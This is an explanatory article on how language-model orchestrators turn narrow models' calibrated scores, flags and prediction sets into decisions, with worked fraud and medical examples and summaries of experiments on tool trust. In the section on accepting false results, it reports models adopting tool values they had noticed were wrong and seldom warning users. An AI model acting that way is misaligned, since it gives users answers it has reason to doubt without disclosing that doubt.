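# How Language Model Orchestrators Handle Calibrated Scores, Thresholds and Base Rates from Narrow Models

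## What a calibrated score means and how it becomes a decision

A language model orchestrator is a large language model, together with the program around it, that calls other software as tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Some of its tools are narrow models, each built for one prediction task such as detecting fraudulent payments, forecasting demand or finding disease on an X-ray. A detector usually returns a score between 0 and 1, which the orchestrator has to turn into an action. The rules for doing this well come from medical testing and decision theory, and long predate language models.

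*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes language models that classify transactions directly, reason over retrieved evidence, or enrich the data for a separate model to score. An orchestrator instead leaves the scoring to the narrow model and decides what to do with the result. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat prediction and decision as separate problems. A probability of fraud is not enough to decide whether to block a payment, because the decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

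### A fraud score and three possible actions

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) describes a small working example. The narrow model is a set of 300 decision trees trained on PaySim, a synthetic dataset of 6.36 million mobile-money transactions, of which 0.129% are fraudulent. Transactions that score between 0.2 and 0.8 go to an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. The agent can look up the transaction, the score with the five features that contributed most to it, the other accounts involved, and the distance to labelled past examples. It must then return a verdict of fraud, not fraud, or escalate, which hands the case to a person. In a payment system, the first two verdicts would mean blocking the transaction or releasing it.

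One of the cases was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 through an account that had opened with a zero balance and received money from nine different senders. The classifier scored it 0.677. The agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" but returned "not fraud", because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one.

Of 60 such cases, half of them fraudulent, the agent got 39 right (65.0%). A fixed rule that labelled every case scored at or above 0.5 as fraud got 43 right (71.7%). The agent departed from the rule in eight cases, turning six correct answers wrong and two wrong answers right. It never escalated a case. Chance could easily produce a six-to-two split, so the experiment is weak evidence that the agent was worse than the rule. It gives no sign that the agent was better, even though the agent had extra evidence.

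### Calibration and ranking

A score of 0.677 means a 67.7% chance of fraud only if the score is calibrated. Calibrated scores match observed frequencies, so about 20% of cases scored 0.2 turn out positive, and about 70% of cases scored 0.7 do. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a positive case and s for the score, calibration requires Pr(Y = 1 | s = p) = p for every value p that the model outputs.

Sharma's scores are far from calibrated. In the baseline version of the classifier, 103,165 test transactions scored between 0.2 and 0.8. If those scores were calibrated, at least 20,000 of the transactions would have been fraudulent, but only 184 (0.18%) were. The training set-up probably explains the gap. Sharma gave each fraudulent transaction extra weight equal to the ratio of legitimate to fraudulent ones, roughly 770 to 1, so the classifier learned as if the two classes were equally common. Engineers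 often do this when one class is rare, and it pushes the scores far above the true probabilities. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.677 alone that the classifier was trained this way. The balanced sample of 60 cases also hides the problem, because half of those cases were fraudulent by design. In the natural mix, a system that released every transaction scoring between 0.2 and 0.8 would be right 99.8% of the time.

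The same classifier was good at ranking, which is a different ability from calibration. A model ranks well if positive cases tend to score higher than negative ones, whatever the actual values. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Halving every score from a calibrated model doesn't change its AUC, but the scores are no longer calibrated. A model can also be calibrated without being able to rank. A forecaster that gives every case the overall proportion of positives is perfectly calibrated, but as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, its scores don't show which cases are more likely to be positive.

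*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on data from two million patients. Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overestimated risk. If men aged 35 to 74 were treated at a predicted risk of 20% or more, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 and Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore nearly double the number of men treated.

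Models also often lose calibration when they are used in a new population. A model developed where a disease is common can overestimate risk where it is rare, and an overfitted model, one that has learned the noise in its training data, overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. The direction of the error is hard to predict. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model of coronary artery disease developed in a population in which 31% had the disease. It overestimated risk in Innsbruck, even though 44% had the disease there, and only comparing its predictions with outcomes in Innsbruck could reveal the error.

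Even a well-calibrated score describes a group and can be wrong about its members. Suppose that half of the transactions scored 0.2 have a true fraud probability of 0.4 and the other half have a probability of 0. The score is calibrated but wrong for every transaction. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) call this error grouping loss in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. Adjusting the score can't remove it, but information from outside the score can. The best statistical argument for putting a language model after a detector is that the model may use details of the case that separate the two halves.

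### From a flag to a probability

Many tools return only a flag, "suspicious" or "clear", with some published figures about how the detector performs. Turning a flag into a probability takes a few standard quantities:

- Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, before anyone looks at the detector's output.
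- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.
- The likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate: how many times more probable a flag is in a positive case than in a negative one.

People often confuse sensitivity, the share of positive cases that are flagged, with positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are positive. A detector that catches 90% of frauds can still be wrong about most of the transactions it flags. In the following example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate screens 10,000 cases, and only the base rate changes.

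| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 100 | 1,000 |
| Negative cases | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Positive cases flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Negative cases flagged | 495 | 450 |
| All flags | 585 | 1,350 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 67% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but at the lower base rate there are so many negative cases that 5% of them far outnumber the positive ones.

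Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the table, and its simplest form uses odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of 18/117 = 15%. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which become 18 to 9, a probability of 67%. The odds form separates the detector's contribution (18) from the population's (1 to 99 or 1 to 9), which makes it easy to see which number has to change when the detector is used on a new population.

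*KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik* (Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff, 2026) shows the same effect in an AI model that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in electrocardiograms that appear normal. The model had an AUC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity (one minus the false positive rate) of 79.5%. In the original study population, where 8.4% had the disorder, 26% of positive results would be correct. Among 50-year-olds in general, where about 0.5% have it, 1.9% would be correct. These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, but in practice they may differ.

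Doctors find this arithmetic hard, but much easier when the figures are counts of patients instead of percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on a bowel cancer screening test with a base rate of 0.3%, a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 3%. The correct probability of cancer after a positive result is about 5%. Of 24 physicians given percentages, one came close to this answer, compared with 16 of another 24 given counts. Counts leave less to calculate because they already include the base rate.

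Unlike a flag, a calibrated score already reflects the base rate of the population that supplied the calibration data. An orchestrator that lowers a calibrated 0.2 "because fraud is rare" therefore counts the base rate twice. It should adjust the score only if the base rate has changed since calibration. A score also carries more information than a flag. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) notes that a single cut-off reduces a graded result to two values. A flag therefore doesn't distinguish a transaction just over the threshold from one far above it.

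### From a probability to an action

Suppose that the probability of fraud is p, that the only options are to block or to release, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the transaction is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Releasing is a mistake only if the transaction is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice once

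p × miss cost ≥ (1 − p) × false-alarm cost,

and solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. Elkan (2001) gives the standard derivation for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and concludes that it can be rational to refuse a large card transaction that is probably legitimate.

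With a threshold of 0.20, a flag in the 10,000-case example justifies blocking a transaction at the 10% base rate, where it means a 67% chance of fraud, but not at the 1% base rate, where it means a 15% chance. The total costs confirm this if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 4. At the 1% base rate, blocking all 585 flagged transactions costs 495, while releasing them all costs 90 × 4 = 360. At the 10% base rate, blocking all flagged transactions costs 450, while releasing them costs 3,600. An orchestrator that blocks every flagged transaction therefore makes the wrong choice at the 1% base rate, even though the detector performs as specified in both populations.

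A decision threshold also implies a ratio of harms. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) observe in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The odds at his threshold, 1 to 4, equal the ratio of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy to that of a missed cancer. By the same reasoning, the cut-off of 0.5 in Sharma's comparison would, for a calibrated score, treat a blocked customer and a missed fraud as equally harmful, which few banks would accept.

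The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing often fails in practice. The general formula replaces the false-alarm cost with how much better it is to release a legitimate transaction than to block it, and the miss cost with how much better it is to block a fraudulent one than to release it. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraud gains the bank $20, refusing a good customer loses $20, approving a fraud loses the full amount, and approving a good customer earns 2% of the amount. Under the general formula, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction at a fraud probability of about 15% and a $1,000 one at about 4%, so the threshold depends on the amount. A third option is to refer the transaction to a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) shows that if review has a fixed cost and makes no errors, it is the best choice for a middle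 band of probabilities, provided the cost is low enough.

All of this assumes that p is a real probability. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that the owner of a calibrated classifier knows how to move the threshold when costs or the class balance change. With an uncalibrated classifier, the new threshold can't be calculated from the scores, although a person with enough labelled cases can still search for a cut-off that works. According to Perez-Lebel and colleagues, when a bad score leads to the wrong action, the expected loss per case is the sum of the two error costs times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. For the flags at the 1% base rate, that is 5 × (0.20 − 0.154), or about 0.23 per flag. The total over 585 flags is 135, the difference between 495 and 360.

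They also prove that the best rule that uses only the score is to recalibrate it and apply the cost-based threshold. An orchestrator that sees only the score can therefore at best match a line of code that applies this rule. To do better, the orchestrator needs other evidence about the case and must weigh it properly.

### Where an orchestrator can go wrong

To act on a tool's score, the orchestrator has to read it, trust it to the right degree, combine it with the base rate and any other evidence, and compare the result with a threshold. Researchers study these steps in different ways, so the kind of evidence differs from step to step.

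A language model can fail to read a score for simple technical reasons, such as a limit on input length. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, audited a pipeline in which a language model judges Bitcoin transactions after a detector has scored them for money laundering. When they capped the judge's input at a length too short for its instructions, two models returned no valid verdicts in 720 calls each. Language models can also misread error bars and prediction sets (lists of possible labels, built to contain the true one with a stated frequency). Researchers look for these subtler failures by presenting the same output in several formats.

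Chaughule and colleagues tested how much language models trust a score by writing matched cases in which the facts plainly settled the answer, then attaching a score that contradicted them. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the pipeline, followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, Qwen2.5 14B in 42% and Llama 3.1 70B in 16%. The prompt told the models to match their verdict to a risk tier computed from the score, so they were partly following instructions. All three models date from 2024, so the results are little guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

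Word problems like the physicians' cancer question are convenient for testing how a model combines probabilities because Bayes' rule gives one right answer, but they leave out doubt about whether the figures can be trusted. Testing how a model compares a score with a threshold requires a different design. The experimenter varies the probability or the costs to find where the choice flips, which is the model's implicit threshold. In the Bitcoin pipeline, the Llama judge flagged no samples at scores of 0.1 and 0.3, 15% at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7 and 0.9, so its choice flipped somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The instruction about risk tiers may explain that too.

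Checking how a stated belief becomes an action requires a record of both. Sharma's agent named the score as its strongest evidence but decided against it, and only the stored transcript shows this. In a larger system, even the final outcome can be a misleading guide to how a model used the score. The Bitcoin judge went from flagging no cases to flagging all of them as the score rose, yet the chance of a final flag changed by only 0.037, because a later check rejected most of the judge's flags and a fixed rule about wallet scores produced most of the rest.

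Only experiments with real narrow models cover every step from score to decision, and they tend to make the steps hard to separate. When Sharma's agent overruled the classifier eight times, it may have discounted the score or given too much weight to the nearest past example, and these two faults need different fixes.

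## How scores and error bars are written for the language model

A narrow model's score reaches the language model as text in the prompt, next to the instructions, the case notes and the output of other tools. The program that wraps the narrow model determines what this text contains. It may be only a name and a number, such as "risk: 0.83".

### What a bare number leaves out

A reader can't tell what "risk: 0.83" measures. It could be a calibrated probability of fraud, a rank among last month's transactions, or the raw output of a classifier trained with heavy class weights, like Sharma's. If weighting fraud cases 770 to 1 were the only distortion in Sharma's scores, a score of 0.83 (odds of 4.9 to 1) would correspond to true odds of 4.9 to 770, or a fraud probability of about 0.6%.

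In preliminary tests for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), language models sometimes took higher numbers on a probability scale to mean less likely, so the researchers added an instruction that higher means more likely.

This invented example puts a bare tool result beside a complete one:

| | Bare result | Complete result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | risk: 0.83 | probability of fraud 0.83, probability legitimate 0.17 |
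| Event | missing | customer reports the payment as fraud within 90 days |
| Calibration data | missing | 2.1 million card payments, January to June 2026, 0.8% fraudulent |
| Threshold | missing | block at 0.20 or above |
| Interval | missing | 0.74 to 0.90 across 100 retrained copies of the model |
| Model version | missing | 4.2, recalibrated July 2026 |

The calibration data let the orchestrator notice a prior shift, a change in the base rate since calibration. The version number matters because a threshold chosen for one version's scores may be wrong for the next.

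The interval is the easiest field to misread. A payment is either fraudulent or not, so a range of 0.74 to 0.90 describes uncertainty about the probability of fraud. If 0.83 is the mean of that uncertain probability, the width of the range does not affect the choice between blocking and releasing, because the expected cost of each action is linear in the probability. The width matters when the orchestrator can gather more evidence before deciding. If a wide range straddles the threshold, another check could change the decision, but here the whole range is far above the threshold of 0.20.

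Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that the usual interfaces between components strip out information about uncertainty. A near-tie and a confident decision can produce the same tool call or structured field, and the tidy format makes the result look more reliable than it is. When they passed an uncertainty signal along with the result, overconfidence fell in every language model they tested. They also argue that a single confidence number isn't enough because it doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from, and they propose passing on part of the upstream model's internal state. That argument fits a chain of language models better than a fraud detector, whose calibrated probability is enough to choose the action with the lowest expected cost unless the recipient has other evidence.

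A program that weighs evidence by its reliability must be given that reliability. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes an agent memory that uses Bayes' rule to determine which of several conflicting statements is current. The standard pipeline passed on statements without their reliabilities, so the program treated them all as equally reliable. It scored 67.1, while a rule that kept the latest statement scored 73.5. With reliabilities that reflected how far each source could be trusted, the program scored 100 and the simple rule scored 74.3.

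### Prediction intervals and conformal prediction

A demand forecaster can report its uncertainty as a range. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of forecasts made by language models, defines a prediction interval as a bounded numerical range at a stated confidence level. About 90% of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the true value, and the share that do is called the coverage. A classifier can report its uncertainty as a prediction set of possible labels.

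Conformal prediction is a way to build such ranges and sets around the output of any model. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common "split" version. For an X-ray classifier and a target of 90% coverage, it works like this:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the classifier didn't train on. This is the calibration set; suppose it has n = 99 X-rays.
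2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true label fits the classifier's output. The simplest choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate. Here that is 0.90 × 100, the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new X-ray, list every label whose nonconformity score would be 0.80 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

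If the classifier gives pneumonia 0.52, heart failure 0.27, tuberculosis 0.16 and no finding 0.05, the prediction set is pneumonia and heart failure. For a numerical forecast, the nonconformity score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error in the calibration set is 35 units and the new forecast is 400, the interval runs from 365 to 435.

The method relies on the new case being exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, or even good. A poor classifier still has 90% coverage, but its sets are larger.

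### What coverage does not promise

The guarantee is an average over many cases and many possible calibration sets, so it doesn't mean that this particular X-ray has a 90% chance of showing pneumonia or heart failure. A tool could cover 95% of cases in a group that makes up 80% of patients, but only 70% of the remaining cases, and still reach 90% overall (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70). Hullman and colleagues point out that published work sometimes wrongly describes these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. Some variants guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance, but they need more data. The ordinary guarantee can also fail if the population changes after calibration.

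A prediction set also leaves open what to do with it. Unlike a calibrated probability, it doesn't show which of its labels is more likely, so the best action depends on what the reader adds. Hullman and colleagues list several strategies that a reader might follow. Suppose that a skin-image tool with 90% coverage returns "psoriasis or melanoma", that the reader believes psoriasis to be 19 times as common, and that a 20% chance of melanoma justifies a referral. Three of these strategies then give different answers:

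| Use of the set | Implied chance of melanoma | Refer? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the set 90% and divide it by how common each disease is | 4.5% | No |
| Treat both labels as equally likely | 50% | Yes |
| Choose the action with the least bad worst case | not needed | Yes, if a missed melanoma is worse than a needless referral |

Unlike these strategies, the ideal one would use records of how often each disease was present when the tool returned this set, but an orchestrator will rarely have them. A tool that can supply calibrated probabilities should therefore return them along with the set.

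Language models can at least use a set to narrow down their options. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) built a conformal set of answers to a multiple-choice question, deleted the other options and asked the language model again. This improved accuracy on general-knowledge and tool-selection questions. The scores mostly came from the language model itself, but the method also accepts scores from another model, so a narrow model could supply them. The language model can't recover the right answer if pruning removes it. If the model is right on 80% of the full questions and the sets keep the right answer 95% of the time, it must be right on more than about 84% of the pruned questions that still contain the right answer for pruning to improve accuracy.

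### Whether language models weight inputs by their reliability

Error bars are useful only if the reader gives a noisy number less weight than a precise one. For two independent, unbiased estimates with standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average uses

weight on the first = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

An estimate with twice the standard error of the other therefore gets a quarter of its weight.

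*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine language models against this rule. The models estimated a quantity, such as the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path, from a text description, from an image, and from both together. Their errors on text alone and on images alone show how much weight each source should get when both are available. The researchers also blurred some images and switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could.

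On the path task, GPT-5 Mini had an error of 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, where 1 is the error of always giving the average answer. If we treat these figures as standard errors, the image should get 1/400 of the weight of the text, but it still pulled the model's combined estimates away from the nearly perfect text answer. GPT-5 Mini did best of the nine models on a separate measure, but that measure checks only whether a model shifts in the right direction when its inputs become noisier or it gets more background information, not whether its weights are correct. In a task on the lengths of two lines, many of the models did rely less on the image when it was blurred, and Llama 4 Maverick combined text and images more accurately than the best weighted average.

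In these experiments the model had to detect the noise for itself, whereas a tool's output can include a margin of error. No published study appears to vary the error bars in a tool's output while keeping the estimate the same. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which the model is told how accurate a source has been. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models follow a source's wrong answer more often as its stated accuracy rises.

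A language model can still respond to a suggestion in a way that doesn't match its stated accuracy. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models of about two billion parameters multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a suggested answer from a predictor whose accuracy was stated as r. If the predictor's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 3r / (1 − r). At r = 25%, the accuracy of guessing, this factor is 1, so the suggestion should change nothing. Below 25%, it should count against the answer. A Qwen model and a Gemma model both moved substantially towards the suggested answer at a stated accuracy of 25%, and even at zero, which should have ruled that answer out. But they moved away from an option when told in words that it was wrong.

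Larger models vary widely in how closely they follow a source's track record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has the better track record. They asked each model which source had been more reliable and, in a separate request, which claim it supported. Then they swapped the two track records. A model that always followed the better record would change its choice every time, a shift of 100 percentage points.

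| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

The researchers don't define a correct choice, but only the track record changes, so a shift near zero means the model ignored it. Putting a source's reliability in a tool result may therefore have no effect, even on a model that can read it correctly. Instructions can help. Adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the shift by 39 and 47 points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, compared with a structured record of the same facts. A model with 9 billion parameters showed no comparable change.

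### Adding the tool's uncertainty to the model's own

A program around the language model can also track the uncertainty itself. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, do this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The full formula for a system that calls a tool includes terms that are very hard to estimate. They simplify it for cases where the answer follows almost directly from the tool's result and the question contains everything needed to call the tool:

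total uncertainty = entropy of the tool's result + entropy of the language model's answer, given that result

If a detector gives fraud a probability of 0.83, the first term is 0.66 bits. If the language model then gives the same answer in ten runs, its estimated entropy is zero. A measure based only on the language model would show complete certainty, but the sum is still 0.66 bits.

They tested the method on invented questions about flower species and diabetes treatment, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a simulated classifier that picked a class at random in half the cases. With Llama 3 8B on the flower questions, the sum of the tool's entropy and the language model's entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.845, compared with 0.806 for the tool's entropy alone and 0.615 for the language model's alone. With Mistral 7B on the diabetes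 questions, the tool's entropy alone did almost as well as the sum, at 0.781 against 0.782. The method assumes that the tool's probabilities are correct. It also can't determine whether to block or release, because fraud probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17 have the same entropy. It therefore suits deciding when to escalate a case to a person.

If a tool doesn't report its uncertainty, the agent can't easily work it out. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about both tool results and messages from users. In the paper's tests on simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, common measures of the agent's own uncertainty predicted whether it would fail, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.69, in many cases little better than guessing. Lin and colleagues list several methods from 2026 that estimate confidence in tool outputs or return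 calibrated signals to the agent.

### Wording, number formats and stray numbers

The same probability can lead to different advice depending on which outcome the prompt names. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 240 scenarios about decisions in areas such as medicine and finance. One version of each scenario gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and the other gave the matching chance of failure, 40%. Across the seven models, the change in wording changed the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

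Only 0.6% of cases flipped between yes and no. The other changes were all into or out of "uncertain". In the most common change, the answer was "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. If an orchestrator escalates uncertain cases, reporting "probability of fraud" instead of "probability legitimate" could therefore change how many cases reach a person. The scenarios involved no tools and mostly had no correct answer, so the experiment measures consistency rather than decision quality.

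A simple remedy is to state both probabilities. In a follow-up with three of the models, this cut the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the variation between repeated runs of one prompt. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves only reduced it to 22.8%.

When a tool reports a score in words, the language model may read it as a different probability from the one intended. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to put a number on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but gave "possible" an average of about 51%, compared with 37% in studies of people. If a tool's designer used "possible" to mean 37% and the threshold were 40%, a model that read it as 51% would place the score above the threshold and take the wrong action. Earlier research that they discuss found that language models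 assign a higher number to the same expression when it describes a statement they already treat as true, so a tool's "low risk" may convey different probabilities in different cases.

The format of a number also affects how people read it. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a 5% risk generally seems smaller than 1 in 20, which seems smaller than 10 in 200. There appears to be no published test on language models that changes only the format of a tool's score (0.07, 7% or "7 in 100"), or that adds or removes an interval.

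Other numbers in the prompt can pull a judgement towards them, an effect called anchoring. The classic experiment pairs the question of how many African countries belong to the United Nations with either a low number (10) or a high one (65). *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeats this experiment with language models. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) report that irrelevant numbers shift the judgements of language models, and trace the effect inside Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that giving models a deliberately misleading range for earlier observations increased the models' errors.

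The complete tool result contains several numbers besides the score, and the language model could anchor on them. A base rate of 0.8% or a threshold of 0.20 could make it treat a calibrated score of 0.83 as lower than it is. Clear labels may reduce this risk, and figures that don't affect the decision can go in a log instead of the prompt. No one has yet tested whether the extra fields lead to better decisions than a bare score.

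## Whether the agent believes the tool's result

An orchestrator that reads a tool's results correctly can still ignore sound ones or accept false ones. General scepticism makes it accept fewer false results but ignore more sound ones, so a test that measures only one of these errors can make a poor agent look good.

An agent can use good judgement and still accept a false result. Suppose a tool answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the agent alone answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of the questions, made up of 19% where the tool is right and 4% where the agent is right. An agent with no other evidence should therefore follow the tool whenever they disagree. It will then give up a correct answer on 4% of the questions, and an experiment that includes only those questions will record a failure every time.

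Most experiments on trust in tools use tools that return an answer without a probability. These experiments can show whether a model adopts or rejects a finding of pneumonia, but not whether it gives more weight to a calibrated score of 0.95 than to one of 0.60. They are indirect evidence about how an orchestrator treats calibrated scores.

### Ignoring a sound result

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and a simulated tool returns a value that contradicts the one the model has probably memorised, such as a company's share price. The model passes if it calls the tool and uses the returned value in its answer. The other 250 tasks are controls that the model should answer without a tool.

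The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, passed 86.33% of the tool tasks. The most common failure was not calling the tool. Excluding two Llama 3.1 models, the models skipped the call in 12% to 29% of tasks but ignored a returned value in only 0.7% to 5.5%. Llama 3.1 8B ignored 30% of the results, although it called tools even in 98% of the controls.

The median share of ignored results across the same 17 models also varied by field, at 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models remember plausible share prices and market capitalisations, which compete with the tool's values, but describes the gap without claiming it proves that finance is harder. Both figures include some faithful paraphrases, because they come from a simple rule that counts a result as ignored if the expected value is missing from the answer.

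The agent has no memory of a new transaction's fraud score to weigh against the tool's result, but it can weigh other evidence about the case, as Sharma's agent did with a similar past example.

### Accepting a false result

Rejecting a surprising tool result counts as a failure in ToolFailBench but as a success in an experiment where the tools are corrupted. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran such an experiment on 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. They replaced the correct content with plausible errors, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They counted how often the error reached the final answer, overall and on items that the model could answer correctly without the tool.

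| Tool | Error adopted, all items | Error adopted, items the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the false search results. Models often adopted errors even after noticing them. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in at least 88% of the code runs in which they then adopted the false value, and mentioned the correct value in at least 64% of those runs. Across the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that contained an adopted error included a warning to the user.

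Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models to take the labels into account. The labels were the closest thing in the experiment to confidence scores, but they had little effect. The models adopted 71.5% of the results labelled 0.10 and 73.7% of those labelled 0.95. Word labels made slightly more difference: the models adopted 70.3% of the results labelled "Low" and 74.9% of those labelled "High".

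An instruction to compare search results with prior knowledge cut the adoption of false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also cut accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every false answer it prevented became a correct one, the instruction would improve accuracy only if the search were wrong more than about 30% of the time. An instruction to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption less, to 70.0%, but left accuracy unchanged.

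These errors were artificial and deliberately plausible. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the natural errors of real image tools, including object detectors and text readers, in an agent running on Qwen3-VL-30B. They asked the agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call corrected a wrong answer 11.8% of the time and made a right answer wrong 9.9% of the time, so the harm nearly cancelled the benefit. In a sample of 309 calls where the agent had been right and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 (13.9%). That rate is rough because a language model judged which tool outputs were wrong, and two runs of the judging disagreed on 35% of cases.

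The agent gave much more weight to a direct contradiction. Liu and colleagues showed it photographs of objects known to be present, together with a text message in place of a detector's output. When the message confirmed the object, the agent gave an average probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the message reported that the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 0.142. Telling the agent to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the average only to 0.461.

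### A classifier that reports its confidence

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave a language model agent a real narrow model as its tool, a graph neural network that used citation links to sort research papers into 40 subject classes. The tool returned a label with a confidence score. In a separate call, the agent could request an anomaly score, which the instructions described as higher when the classifier was more likely to be wrong.

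An agent running on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the classifier 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on how similar a paper was to its neighbours in the network. With so little disagreement, the agent could hardly have treated low-confidence labels differently from the rest. In 83% of cases it made only one tool call, though it was allowed six, and so never looked at the anomaly score.

This behaviour, which Wang and Vemuri call parroting, was often sensible, because the classifier was more accurate than the agent without tools in every group of papers. Among papers whose neighbours mostly belonged to the same class, the classifier was right 71% of the time and the agent without tools was right 42% of the time. Agents running on Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B followed the classifier much less, agreeing with it 53% and 60% of the time. As a result, they were less accurate, scoring 32% and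 36% where the classifier scored 49% on the same papers.

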